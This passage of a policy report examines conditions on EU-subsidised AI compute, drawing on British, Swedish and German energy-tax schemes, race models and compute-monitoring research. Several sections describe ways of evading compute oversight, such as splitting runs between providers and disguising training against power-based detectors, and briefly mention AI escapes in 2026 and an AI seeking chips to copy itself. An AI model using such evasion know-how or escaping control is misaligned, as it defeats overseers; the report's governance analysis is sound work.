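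The government negotiated a target with each industry's trade association, and then agreed targets for individual sites or groups of sites. The firms knew far more than the officials about what saving energy would cost them. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, list several signs that the targets were easy:

- The targets required energy efficiency to improve by 11 per cent on average between 2000 and 2010. The government assumed that 4.8 per cent would have happened anyway, but two other official forecasts put the figure at 9.5 and 11.5 per cent.
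- By the end of 2002 the participating industries reported savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, against a target of 2.5 million for 2010. More than half of this came from a collapse in steel production.
- Industries chose their own baseline year. More than two-thirds chose one before 2000, and some went back to 1990, so they could count savings from before the scheme existed.
- A site that missed its target kept the discount if its industry as a whole had met its own. About 250 sites or groups of sites benefited from this in 2004.
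- Firms could have a target adjusted afterwards if their output fell or their products changed.

In the first three compliance periods, 88, 98 and 99 per cent of participants complied.

### The plant-level study

Martin and colleagues studied how firms with agreements behaved compared with firms that paid the full tax. A simple comparison would mislead, because plants chose whether to join, and a plant that already expected to use less energy had a good reason to sign. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the eligibility rules, which depended on whether a plant's processes were regulated for pollution rather than how much energy they used. For example, a factory making glass containers was eligible but one recycling them was not, although both processes use a lot of energy.

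Martin and colleagues compared how energy use changed at eligible and ineligible plants after 2001, using data up to 2004 on about 6,900 plants, with detailed fuel records for about 1,100. The two groups had followed similar trends before the tax, but afterwards electricity use at ineligible plants fell by about 7 per cent relative to eligible ones. Many eligible plants never joined an agreement, so being ineligible raised a plant's chance of paying the full tax by only about 30 percentage points. They scaled up the difference to allow for this, and estimated that paying the full tax cut electricity use by 22.6 per cent compared with having an agreement. Energy spending as a share of output fell by about 17 per cent. They found no significant effect on jobs, revenue or plant closures.

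The electricity estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 36 per cent. The electricity data for 2000 include only 52 eligible plants. If the researchers failed to match some agreements to the right plants, the scaled-up figure is too high, and the 7 per cent is a safer minimum. The effect on total energy use was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Carbon emissions fell by an estimated 8.4 per cent, but this was not significant either.

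Every plant with an agreement had both the discount and a target, so the study can't show what the targets achieved by themselves. It does show that a 15 per cent tax saved more electricity than a 3 per cent tax plus a negotiated target. If the targets saved any electricity, the tax must have had a larger effect than estimated.

### Britain's second scheme

Britain started a new version of the scheme in 2013, and its evaluation was more favourable. Electricity use at most participating sites was at least 4 per cent lower than at similar sites that paid the full tax, according to *Evaluation of the second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2020), a study for BEIS, then the British business and energy ministry. The difference was 11 per cent in industries admitted because they used a lot of energy and faced foreign competition.

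One likely reason is that individual sites could no longer rely on the rest of their industry. A site that missed its target had to pay a "buy-out" fee for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide or lose the discount. But the evaluators left out participants whose buy-out exceeded 20 per cent of their emissions, about 15 per cent of the total, because they judged that the scheme had influenced them less. This probably makes the average effect look larger.

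The evaluators also surveyed 387 participants. Of those that had taken action on energy efficiency, 49 per cent said they would have done the same things, on the same scale and timetable, if they had paid the full tax. Another 6 per cent said they would have done nothing, 24 per cent only some of those things, and 20 per cent would have acted later or on a smaller scale. BEIS estimated that the scheme saved 1.2 to 2.3 terawatt-hours a year, about 1 to 2 per cent of the energy it covered. The government gave up £200 million to £340 million a year in tax, though it also wanted to keep energy-intensive industry in Britain.

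The targets have since become harder for many firms to meet. In 2024, 54.5 per cent of participants that reported on time missed theirs, according to the Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* (2025). Yet participants together cut emissions by 5.9 million tonnes, adjusted for output, against a combined target of 2.5 million, because a few firms beat easy targets by a wide margin. Firms that missed their targets owed £25 a tonne, or £31,425 on average, and 84 per cent of those billed paid by the deadline. The Environment Agency does not claim that the scheme caused the reduction.

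### Sweden's management systems

Sweden asked for procedures instead of a fixed saving. After the European Commission objected to its zero tax on industrial electricity, it introduced the EU minimum of €0.50 per megawatt-hour in 2004. EU rules allowed it to exempt energy-intensive firms that agreed to become more efficient, and from 2005 it did so through a programme known as PFE. Stenqvist and Nilsson (2012), in *Energy efficiency in energy-intensive industries*, describe the terms. Within two years, a company had to:

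- introduce a certified energy management system, which is a documented routine for measuring, planning and reviewing energy use;
- audit its energy use and send the Swedish Energy Agency a list of ways to save electricity;
- adopt purchasing rules that took account of what equipment costs to run.

A company then had three years to carry out every listed measure that would pay for itself within three years. If it broke the agreement, it could be expelled and made to pay the tax for the whole period.

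Almost every participant met these duties. About 100 companies joined, fewer than a tenth of those eligible, but they used 85 per cent of the eligible electricity. The tax relief was worth €500,000 a year to a company using a terawatt-hour. A company using a hundredth of that received only €5,000, which rarely covered the cost of certification.

The companies reported saving 1,450 gigawatt-hours a year, nearly 5 per cent of their electricity use in 2004. The law set no numerical target, but required them to save as much as the tax would have made them save. Stenqvist and Nilsson estimated this at 375 gigawatt-hours, assuming that firms cut electricity use by 1 per cent when its price rises by 1 per cent. Martin and colleagues estimated that firms in Britain cut their use by up to 1.5 per cent for the same price rise, which would raise the required savings to about 570 gigawatt-hours.

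The dispute is about how much would have happened anyway. Companies said that they had already known about 32 per cent of the savings from technical and maintenance measures, and that the audits had identified 43 per cent. From this and other evidence, Stenqvist and Nilsson judged that 30 to 50 per cent of the total would have happened without the programme. They also allowed for up to 5 per cent of double counting:

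- low estimate: 1,450 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 689 gigawatt-hours
- high estimate: 1,450 × 0.70 × 1.00 = 1,015 gigawatt-hours

These percentages are judgements, and the agency that ran the programme paid for the research.

In *Energy efficiency in industry* (2013), the Swedish National Audit Office was much more sceptical, doubting that the programme had improved efficiency significantly. The auditors found that energy use had fallen no more in participating companies than in energy-intensive industries outside the programme, and that participants' electricity use per krona of production had barely changed since 2005. The reported savings were the companies' own estimates, and the agency had done little to check them or to subtract savings that firms would have made anyway.

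The auditors' comparison cannot rule out a modest effect. The saving Stenqvist and Nilsson estimate is 2.3 to 3.4 per cent of electricity use, which ordinary changes in products and output could easily hide. The programme probably saved some electricity, but less than the agency reported. The measures paid for themselves in under 18 months on average, so either the audits found savings that managers had overlooked, or rising electricity prices would soon have led managers to find them anyway.

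Smaller electricity users reported average savings of 9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the largest. BEIS likewise found that the agreements in Britain had more influence on firms that had not managed energy systematically before and less on the very largest.

### Conditions on electricity compensation

The EU's carbon market raises electricity prices because power stations have to pay for their emissions. According to EU Reporter, member states may compensate industries for part of that cost if production might otherwise move to countries with weaker climate rules. One scheme the Commission approved requires companies to act on their energy management plans or cover at least 30 per cent of their electricity use from renewable sources. From 2023 they must also invest at least half the value of the aid in economically feasible efficiency measures or in decarbonising production, EU Reporter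 says.

A spending duty is easy to check against invoices. A company that receives €10 million must show €5 million of suitable investment. But a company that had already planned to spend €5 million on a more efficient furnace can comply without changing its plans. A company can also meet the renewable option without changing its factory, by using guarantees of origin, which certify that someone else has generated renewable power.

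Germany has reported in some detail on a sister scheme, which compensates firms for the national carbon price on fuels instead of electricity. DEHSt, the authority that pays out Germany's electricity compensation (DEHSt, *Electricity price compensation (SPK)*), also runs this scheme, which likewise requires companies to reinvest in return for the aid. In a report to parliament, the federal government describes how it has relaxed the checks after complaints about paperwork (Bundesregierung, 2025). Verifiers no longer have to visit a site if a different body has certified its energy management system. They also don't have to check whether measures that a company has already carried out were economically worthwhile, although such measures are the most likely to have happened anyway.

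Since 2023, companies have had to prove that their emissions intensity is at least a tenth of their industry's average to receive the full compensation rate of 65 to 95 per cent. Without that proof they get 60 per cent. More than half of the applicants for 2023 did not try to provide it. A company receiving the average award of about €125,000 at the lower rate would have received only about €10,000 more at a 65 per cent rate, which might not cover the cost of the accounting, and about €73,000 more at 95 per cent. Industry associations blamed the workload and missing data. They made up 20 of the 29 respondents to the government's consultation, so the complaints come mostly from representatives of the firms receiving the money.

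### Processes, results and disclosure

The schemes impose three kinds of duty on firms. Process duties require them to have a procedure, result duties to reach an outcome, and disclosure duties to provide information.

| Duty | Example | What officials could measure | How it became weaker | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Sweden's certified management systems | Whether the firm had a certificate | The law set no figure for savings, and firms drew up their own lists | Probably modest, and larger at smaller users |
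| Result | Britain's energy targets | Energy used per unit of output | Firms chose early baselines and won later adjustments | Less than a full tax in 2001–04; more from 2013 |
| Disclosure | Britain's performance reports; Germany's proof of emissions intensity | Whether the document arrived | Germany offered a slightly lower rate to firms that skipped it | Not measured separately |

Result duties were the easiest to connect to the public goal, but they were weakened most in negotiation because every detail of a target is worth money to the firm. Firms had less reason to fight process duties, since a certificate commits them to very little. Even so, some Swedish companies left doubtful measures off their lists because listing a measure made it compulsory, and they reported more savings at the end of the programme than they had planned.

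Disclosure was the easiest duty to enforce. In Britain 98.4 per cent of the 2024 reports arrived on time, and about half of the operators warned for missing the deadline sent theirs within ten working days. But reports that arrive on time can still be wrong, and the Environment Agency audits fewer of these firms than it does under compulsory schemes, partly because it fears that heavy checks would put firms off joining.

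### What this means for AI safety conditions

A safety framework is a duty to follow a process, and the Swedish results are another reason to expect that requiring one would mostly affect start-ups and university groups. Sweden's useful addition was a rule that made firms act on audit findings. A funder could likewise require a developer to fix any serious problem found in testing before giving it more computing hours. Firms choose cautiously when they must act on a list they wrote themselves, so an outside tester should write the list of problems.

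An evaluation threshold, meaning a test result that obliges the developer to act, is closer to a result duty and would be open to the same bargaining as the British targets. If a developer privately expects its next model to complete 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and persuades the funder to require extra safeguards only above 60 per cent, it can expect to comply without adding any. The funder could reduce this risk by asking independent evaluators to forecast the score before negotiations start, and by refusing to change the threshold once results are in. Tests also become outdated, so the funder may have to let the evaluators replace them, but the developer should not be able to choose the replacement.

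Britain's buy-out fee would be a poor template for AI safety conditions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so one firm's extra savings can make up for another's shortfall. But if a developer pays a fee and releases a dangerous model, other developers' caution does not remove the danger.

Incident reporting is a disclosure duty without the deadline that makes energy reporting easy to enforce. The Environment Agency knows which firms owe an energy report and can see which reports are missing. A funder doesn't know which firms have had incidents, but it could require a signed return every month, even when there is nothing to report. A missing return would be a visible breach, and the funder could punish a false one like any other false declaration. The German experience suggests that firms should have to file the return to receive any computing hours at all,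 because many will accept slightly less support to avoid the work.

A funder could also plan from the start to measure whether its conditions work. The Swedish auditors wanted any future programme to have a baseline scenario, and Martin and colleagues could measure an effect only because an arbitrary rule had excluded some similar plants. EuroHPC could require safety testing above a fixed number of chip-hours and compare projects just above the threshold with projects just below it. This comparison could work for the many start-ups and researchers using the smaller AI Factories, if applicants did not reduce their requests to stay below the threshold. It would not work for frontier models, because too few developers train them.

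## Is the subsidy large enough for AI developers to accept conditions?

Start-ups and university groups would probably accept demanding conditions in return for free computing time, because most could not pay for it themselves. The American companies that train the leading models would not, because Europe's public money is very small compared with their budgets. A developer accepts a condition only if the safety work, plus any income lost through delay, would cost it less than buying the same computing time elsewhere or, if it can't afford that, losing the whole project.

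### Public money beside private budgets

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the public money for all seven gigafactories at about €10 billion, most of it not yet committed. That is $11.6 billion at September's exchange rate, the amount Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute that quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on its stock-market prospectus.

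Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's revenue and loss come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The figures for Mistral, Europe's strongest developer, come from *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft).

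| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public purchases from one Lot 1 gigafactory, first phase | €200 million ($0.23 billion) over five years |
| Most that public buyers may spend at one Lot 2 gigafactory | €2 billion ($2.3 billion) |
| Public money for all seven gigafactories | about €10 billion ($11.6 billion) |
| Mistral's annual recurring revenue, expected by the end of 2026 | $1 billion |
| Shares Mistral sold in September 2026 | €3 billion ($3.5 billion) |
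| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion |
| OpenAI's operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| Anthropic's compute costs, second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |

The €200 million for a Lot 1 site would pay for less than four days of Anthropic's compute. At €2 per H100-hour, the price in the earlier example, Anthropic's second-quarter spending would have bought about 2.4 billion hours. First-phase public purchases across all seven sites would total 1 billion hours over five years.

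The gap is probably growing. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about two-thirds between the first quarter and the second, judging by the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The first gigafactory is unlikely to open before 2028.

### Operators

The operator has to supply 100 million chip-hours in return for its €200 million, so it gains much less than that sum. Its gain is the profit on those hours and cheaper loans, since banks like to lend against assured income. Suppose it keeps 20 per cent of the price as profit, and the guarantee cuts the interest rate on €588 million of first-phase equipment by one percentage point:

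- profit: 0.20 × €200 million = €40 million
- cheaper loans: 0.01 × €588 million × 5 years ≈ €29 million
- total gain: €69 million

Suppose also that site-wide safety duties, such as recording large jobs and isolating risky experiments, cost €5 million a year, or €25 million over five years. The operator is still €44 million ahead. But if the site is full, it sells about €2 billion of computing time to commercial customers in that time. Most of its costs are fixed, so lost sales reduce profit by almost their full value. If the duties reduced those sales by more than about 2 per cent, the operator would do better to refuse the public contract.

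These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that an operator would tolerate fairly expensive engineering and resist a rule that deterred even one large customer. If European demand turns out to be weak, the operator will accept more conditions, because the public hours would otherwise go unsold. The prospect of up to €800 million in further public purchases for a Lot 1 expansion also makes the operator more willing, if it believes the purchases will happen.

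Some operators can get assured income without EuroHPC. In August, Mistral sold computing time in data centres it had mostly not built yet to five large companies, which committed for around five years with no early exit (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). This is a private version of the guaranteed purchase. One of the five buyers, Caisse des Dépôts, is a French state financial institution, so the state could also have leverage there if it asked for safety terms before signing. Microsoft has also agreed to spend billions on Mistral's European computing infrastructure.

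### Developers who receive free hours

A start-up with €5 million in the bank could not buy the 13-day training run described earlier, which uses 7.9 million hours worth about €16 million. If the funder required outside testing that cost €500,000, the start-up would give up about 3 per cent of the subsidy's value. It would probably also accept a month's delay. Funders have the most leverage over developers like this one, which cannot get the computing any other way.

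Mistral is a harder case. It could easily pay for the same run, which would cost about a week of its expected revenue. A run ten times larger would be worth about €158 million to it. Suppose that safety conditions required €2 million of tests and delayed its new model by a month, and that the model would earn €300 million in its first year. The delay would cost €25 million, so Mistral would still gain €131 million by accepting.

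However, the public buyers are unlikely to have that many hours to give. After ready-made AI services take their share, the seven sites would have about 112 million public hours a year in the first phase, and the larger run would use about 70 per cent of them. A more realistic award of 10 million hours would be worth €20 million, less than the €27 million cost of the conditions, so Mistral would refuse. It might still accept the same tests if evaluators ran them during training without causing delay.

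Mistral may also need free public computing hours less each year. In March it borrowed €722 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent (2026)). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says it plans in the long term "to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves" (Gear Live (2026)). Public equity may give more leverage over Mistral than free hours, since the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the company's €3 billion share sale. An investor can ask for access to safety evaluations before it invests, although the American government's shares in Intel came without any such right.

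### Large commercial customers

A hyperscaler or an American developer renting chips in a gigafactory receives no public money, so a funder has nothing to withhold from it. EuroHPC could impose conditions on it only through the operator's contract, and the customer can rent elsewhere. Renting a whole 25,000-chip site would cost €438 million a year at €2 per chip-hour. If Martin Cid Magazine is right that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent, Anthropic spends about that much every 12 days.

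Such a customer would weigh the duties against what the site offers, such as available electricity or a location that its European clients want. A shortage of chips would make it more willing to accept them. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Duties that a customer already accepts would also add little burden. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, so a contract that repeated its incident-reporting rules should not make them leave. A clause that let a public inspector watch their experiments would be much more likely to do so.

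### How cheap compute can make AI less safe

A funder that gave away hours without any conditions could increase the danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of developers racing to produce a powerful AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The researchers assume that:

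- performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β set how much extra compute improves the results. With β = 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance. The exponent θ sets how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system gets stronger.

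"Safety" is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or 90 per cent. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster and the chances multiply, so two developers at 90 per cent give an 81 per cent chance of a safe outcome. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if nothing goes wrong, and everyone pays a cost d if there is a disaster. Each developer therefore tries to maximise:

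(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − cost of compute

A developer pays for all of its safety work, but its rivals share the benefit. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing only its own spending. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers the chance of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

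To see why, suppose that a developer doubles both kinds of compute. The extra safety work multiplies its safety by 2^α, but the stronger system divides it by 2^(θβ). If θβ is larger than α, the developer becomes less safe. With α = β = 0.5, the values in the researchers' example, this happens when θ is above 1. The figures below start with two developers who each have odds of nine to one, and assume that both double their compute and keep the same split.

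| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's odds after doubling | 10.7 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| Chance that neither causes a disaster, before | 81% | 81% |
| Chance that neither causes a disaster, after | 84% | 78% |

Real developers could change how they split compute between performance and safety, as they can in the researchers' simulations. But with θ = 1.5, a developer that doubled its performance compute from 80 units to 160 would have to raise its safety compute from 20 units to about 57 to stay as safe as before, and competition discourages that increase.

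Jensen and colleagues also looked at subsidies for only one of two developers. An extremely large subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can lower safety unless θ is low. In one example, where they gave a developer compute at half price, the safest choice when θ was very high was to subsidise nobody.

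Subsidising the developer that fears a disaster more doesn't reliably solve the problem, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. The net effect can be worse than subsidising the rival. Jensen and colleagues found that supporting the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve is reliably better only if the two disagree a great deal and only the winner can cause a disaster.

### Paying only for certified safety

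*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises the same researchers' later comparison of three ways to attach conditions: subsidies that developers can spend only on safety research, subsidies for developers certified to meet a safety threshold, and penalties for developers that fall below a threshold. All three generally did better than unrestricted cheap compute. Certification and penalties could be much more effective than safety-only subsidies, both in cost and in the safety they produced.

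Under the certification scheme, an auditor checks a developer's spending plans, and a developer that meets the threshold gets a discount on all its compute. The test is how safe the developer will be after receiving the subsidy, which matters because a developer that was careful before could use the new compute hours to race ahead. EuroHPC would therefore have to assess the project it was about to fund as well as the developer's past conduct.

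A safety-only subsidy is probably weaker because developers can easily move compute between uses. If a developer already planned to spend 5 million hours on safety work and receives 5 million free hours for it, it can switch its own hours to performance. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing quoted in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan also notes that officials would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can make a model more capable.

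Developers might even welcome penalties. If each would prefer to be careful but fears that its rivals won't be, a penalty that binds everyone removes that fear. A European subsidy condition can't bind the whole industry, because the main rivals aren't taking the subsidy.

### How well the model fits Europe

Some of the model's assumptions fit European compute policy poorly. Jensen and colleagues fixed the size of the prize, and they warn that their result about one very large subsidy may fail if developers gain from performance itself. Developers do so at present, as OpenAI and Anthropic each earn at least $10 billion a quarter without having had to win a race outright. A developer with a huge subsidy might therefore keep pushing for performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

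The EU also hopes to bring in new developers, but the model assumes a fixed set of them. Newer work suggests that entry could matter. UChicago Harris describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in their work, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed.

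A small new entrant would hardly change the race, though. If the leader has a performance of 100 and a European developer has 5, a subsidy that doubles the European developer's performance lowers the leader's chance of winning only from 95 to 91 per cent, so the leader has little reason to cut corners in response. But in the version where any developer can cause a disaster, the European developer's own risk still counts in full.

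Nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as the models get bigger, which would suggest a low value. But that evidence dates from 2022 and concerns ordinary conversation. The value could be higher for dangerous abilities such as hacking, because a stronger model gives an attacker more to misuse. They also checked their results by solving many examples rather than proving them, and assumed that compute is the only input. Their model gives funders good reason to worry about unconditional subsidies, but it can't predict how much harm such a subsidy would do.

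### Objections to conditions

Conditions would push large commercial customers, and to some extent Mistral, towards other providers. But a start-up that left would lose its free computing hours and still have to obey the AI Act if it sold its model in Europe. European developers also have a new reason to value computing capacity at home, because in June the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models.

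Others fear that safety duties would slow European firms that are already behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce an American lead of 10 times China's compute to about 9.8 times. Two per cent of the cost of the 13-day run would be about €300,000. The estimate is for big American laboratories, and fixed costs take a larger share of a small project's budget. A €500,000 test would cost more than the subsidy for a project with 200,000 free hours. The funder can avoid this by exempting small projects or paying for the tests.

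Economists' models give mixed results on how strict safety rules should be. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a company supplying AI models may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Minimum standards raise that spending, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice from a chatbot, not catastrophes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one firm that builds a general AI system and a second that adapts it, and finds that weak minimum rules can lower safety. Tsoy finds no such effect when modelling competition between the firms that use the AI, so the danger of weak rules may depend on how the market works.

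Conditions could also favour incumbents, who already have safety teams and lawyers. Tiered duties would help small developers, but safety and competition can still conflict. In the Jensen model, when stronger systems are moderately harder to make safe, a funder does better by backing the more productive developer than by helping a weaker one to catch up. An official who cared only about preventing disasters might therefore concentrate computing hours on Mistral, even though spreading them would be better for competition.

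The risk of political misuse is harder to answer. A government that can stop a developer's computing hours over a safety breach could also threaten to stop them for unrelated reasons. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes a possible example of political misuse in the United States, where officials restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 model after a report that someone had found a way round its safeguards, then later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Third Way asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 has similar abilities, in the same way, or were punishing Anthropic after a falling-out with the Department of War.

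EU funders have less freedom to act like this, because they must treat comparable applicants alike and recipients can sue. A published list of duties and an outside body to judge breaches would protect developers further. Even so, the developers a funder has most leverage over are also the least able to resist an improper demand. A start-up that depends on subsidised computing time may comply rather than spend a year in court.

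Some proposals would avoid the problem by rewarding safety instead of requiring it. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits for safety research and an advantage in public procurement for AI systems verified as safe, partly because incentives are politically easier than mandates. Officials could still misuse these incentives, since someone has to decide which systems count as safe.

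### How much frontier development would fall outside

Conditions on the public hours would cover start-ups, researchers and the winners of EuroHPC's competitions for open frontier models. They would also cover developers who receive hours from national governments, if those governments adopted the same rules. Together, the first-phase public hours at all seven sites equal about 23,000 H100 chips running continuously for five years, slightly fewer chips than JUPITER has today.

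Most frontier development would fall outside the conditions. Anthropic's compute contracts come to $630 billion by Tully's count, and Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. All the public money for gigafactories is less than 2 per cent of the lower figure. If EuroHPC also bound every commercial customer on every site, its conditions would cover facilities costing about €30 billion, or between 5 and 6 per cent of the lower figure. These sums cover different periods and kinds of spending, but the percentages would be smaller if the comparison included OpenAI, Google and every Chinese developer.

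The computing that the subsidy doesn't cover includes much of the work that the AI Act may not reach either. Gan calculates from one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending is for purposes other than serving paying customers. Much of that is probably research on unreleased models. A European funder could set conditions on this research only if the laboratory chose to do it in a gigafactory.

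## What would an enforceable safety condition say?

An enforceable condition specifies in advance the event that triggers the duty, the evidence the recipient must hand over, who judges that evidence, the deadline, and the consequence of missing it. The three example clauses below do this for tests during training, incident reports and access for an outside evaluator.

The wording has to be complete because buyers may not fill the gaps themselves. The European Commission (2025) has backed model contract clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI, and there is a lighter version for other systems. Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the light version has no default terms on audits or corrective action, so each buyer must write its own or go without. The national authorities that will hand out gigafactory hours would be in the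 same position if EuroHPC gave them only a list of principles.

### What an operator can see

An operator learns a good deal about its customers from billing them and keeping the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) identifies which of this information could support AI rules and how customers might try to get around them.

| Record | Does the operator have it? | What it shows | How a customer could evade it |
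|---|---|---|---|
| Name, bank details, location | Yes | Who is renting | False documents or a front company |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes | The largest run the customer could have made | Splitting the run between providers |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the job looks like training | Altering the job, usually at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip is | Some operators do | A closer estimate of the run's size | The same |
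| Code, data, the model's answers | No | Whether an evaluation took place, and its result | – |

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35 per cent of peak they would perform 9.1 × 10²⁴, just under the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The invoice therefore can't show whether the run crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended a threshold in total operations, which providers can estimate from the hours they bill. A contract can avoid disputes about chip efficiency by setting the threshold in chip-hours.

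Operators can also tell training from inference, the everyday use of a finished model, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanges little data with the outside world. By 2022 researchers could sort AI jobs by type of model with 95 per cent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a classification triggers a report to a regulator.

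Newer methods measure power use, which an inspector can do without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip and separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models the classifier had not seen. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training in the power use of a whole site. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an operator that checked 300 honest inference jobs a month would wrongly flag about three, so an alarm should lead to a question before anyone considers a penalty.

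Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step helped hide runs, and the method still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs over a full day. In small-scale trials, this disguise increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. For the 13-day run described earlier, which costs about €16 million, that would add roughly €15 million to €42 million.

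None of this shows what a model can do. Operators' contracts normally forbid them to look at a customer's code or data except for maintenance or legal orders. Public users of a gigafactory may leave more records than other customers, because EuroHPC JU is buying managed services that include tools for tracking experiments and storing models. The contract should state whether an evaluator may read those records. Otherwise an operator that opened them could be breaking its promises to the customer.

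Identity checks are easier, since very few customers rent enough chips for a large run. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the closer checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately owns a company. Egan and Heim add that a customer might be an AI system seeking chips to copy itself onto, so providers should confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity. That risk seems more plausible after the escapes of summer 2026 than it did in 2023.

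### A clause on testing during training

This clause would go into the terms on which developers receive public computing hours. EuroHPC has a precedent for writing such terms. Under EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), the draft contract for a mid-range supercomputer, EuroHPC and the host draw up the user conditions together.

> A developer that will use more than 1 million H100-equivalent hours of public computing time within 12 months, counting all its affiliates and all sites, must first give the evaluator its safety framework and a test plan. For each test result that would signal danger, the plan must name the safeguard the developer will then have in place. The developer may not weaken either document without the evaluator's written consent. The evaluator tests the developer's most capable existing model before training starts. EuroHPC then releases the hours in four equal blocks.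 At the end of each block, the developer gives the evaluator a saved copy of the new model, and the evaluator reports on it within three days while training continues. EuroHPC releases the third block only after receiving results for the first, and the fourth only after results for the second. If a result reaches a danger level in the plan, the developer stops training until the evaluator confirms that the safeguard works.

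At 35 per cent of peak speed, one million hours provides about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the AI Act's threshold. Adding up hours across sites matters because a developer can start training a model at one provider and continue at another.

The staggered release allows testing without a pause. If a developer used a whole 25,000-chip site for 13 days, each block would last a little over three days, so the evaluator's report on the first block would arrive just before the third block was due. That is tight, but most public projects will move more slowly. At €2 an hour, a Lot 2 site's first contract would provide about 24 million hours a year for development work, so a 7.9-million-hour run would take four months even if no other project used those hours.

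The clause freezes the safety framework because developers change their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept its commitments.

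The scores cover companies' written commitments, and a firm may do more in practice than it promises, but a contract depends on the written promise. California already fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of a violation is unclear. They also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so a funder could ask for much more without inventing anything new.

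The idea of pairing test results with safeguards comes from the risk-management approach Stelling and colleagues used as their yardstick. A plan might specify that if the model completes more than 30 per cent of the evaluator's network-intrusion tasks, no single employee will be able to copy its weights. The evaluator can check this by asking an employee to try.

A developer may also change a model after its last test. The European Commission's model clauses cover this with the term "substantial modification", which includes changes after delivery that the supplier did not foresee in its original assessment. A compute contract could require a new test whenever the developer uses subsidised hours for further training that was not in the plan.

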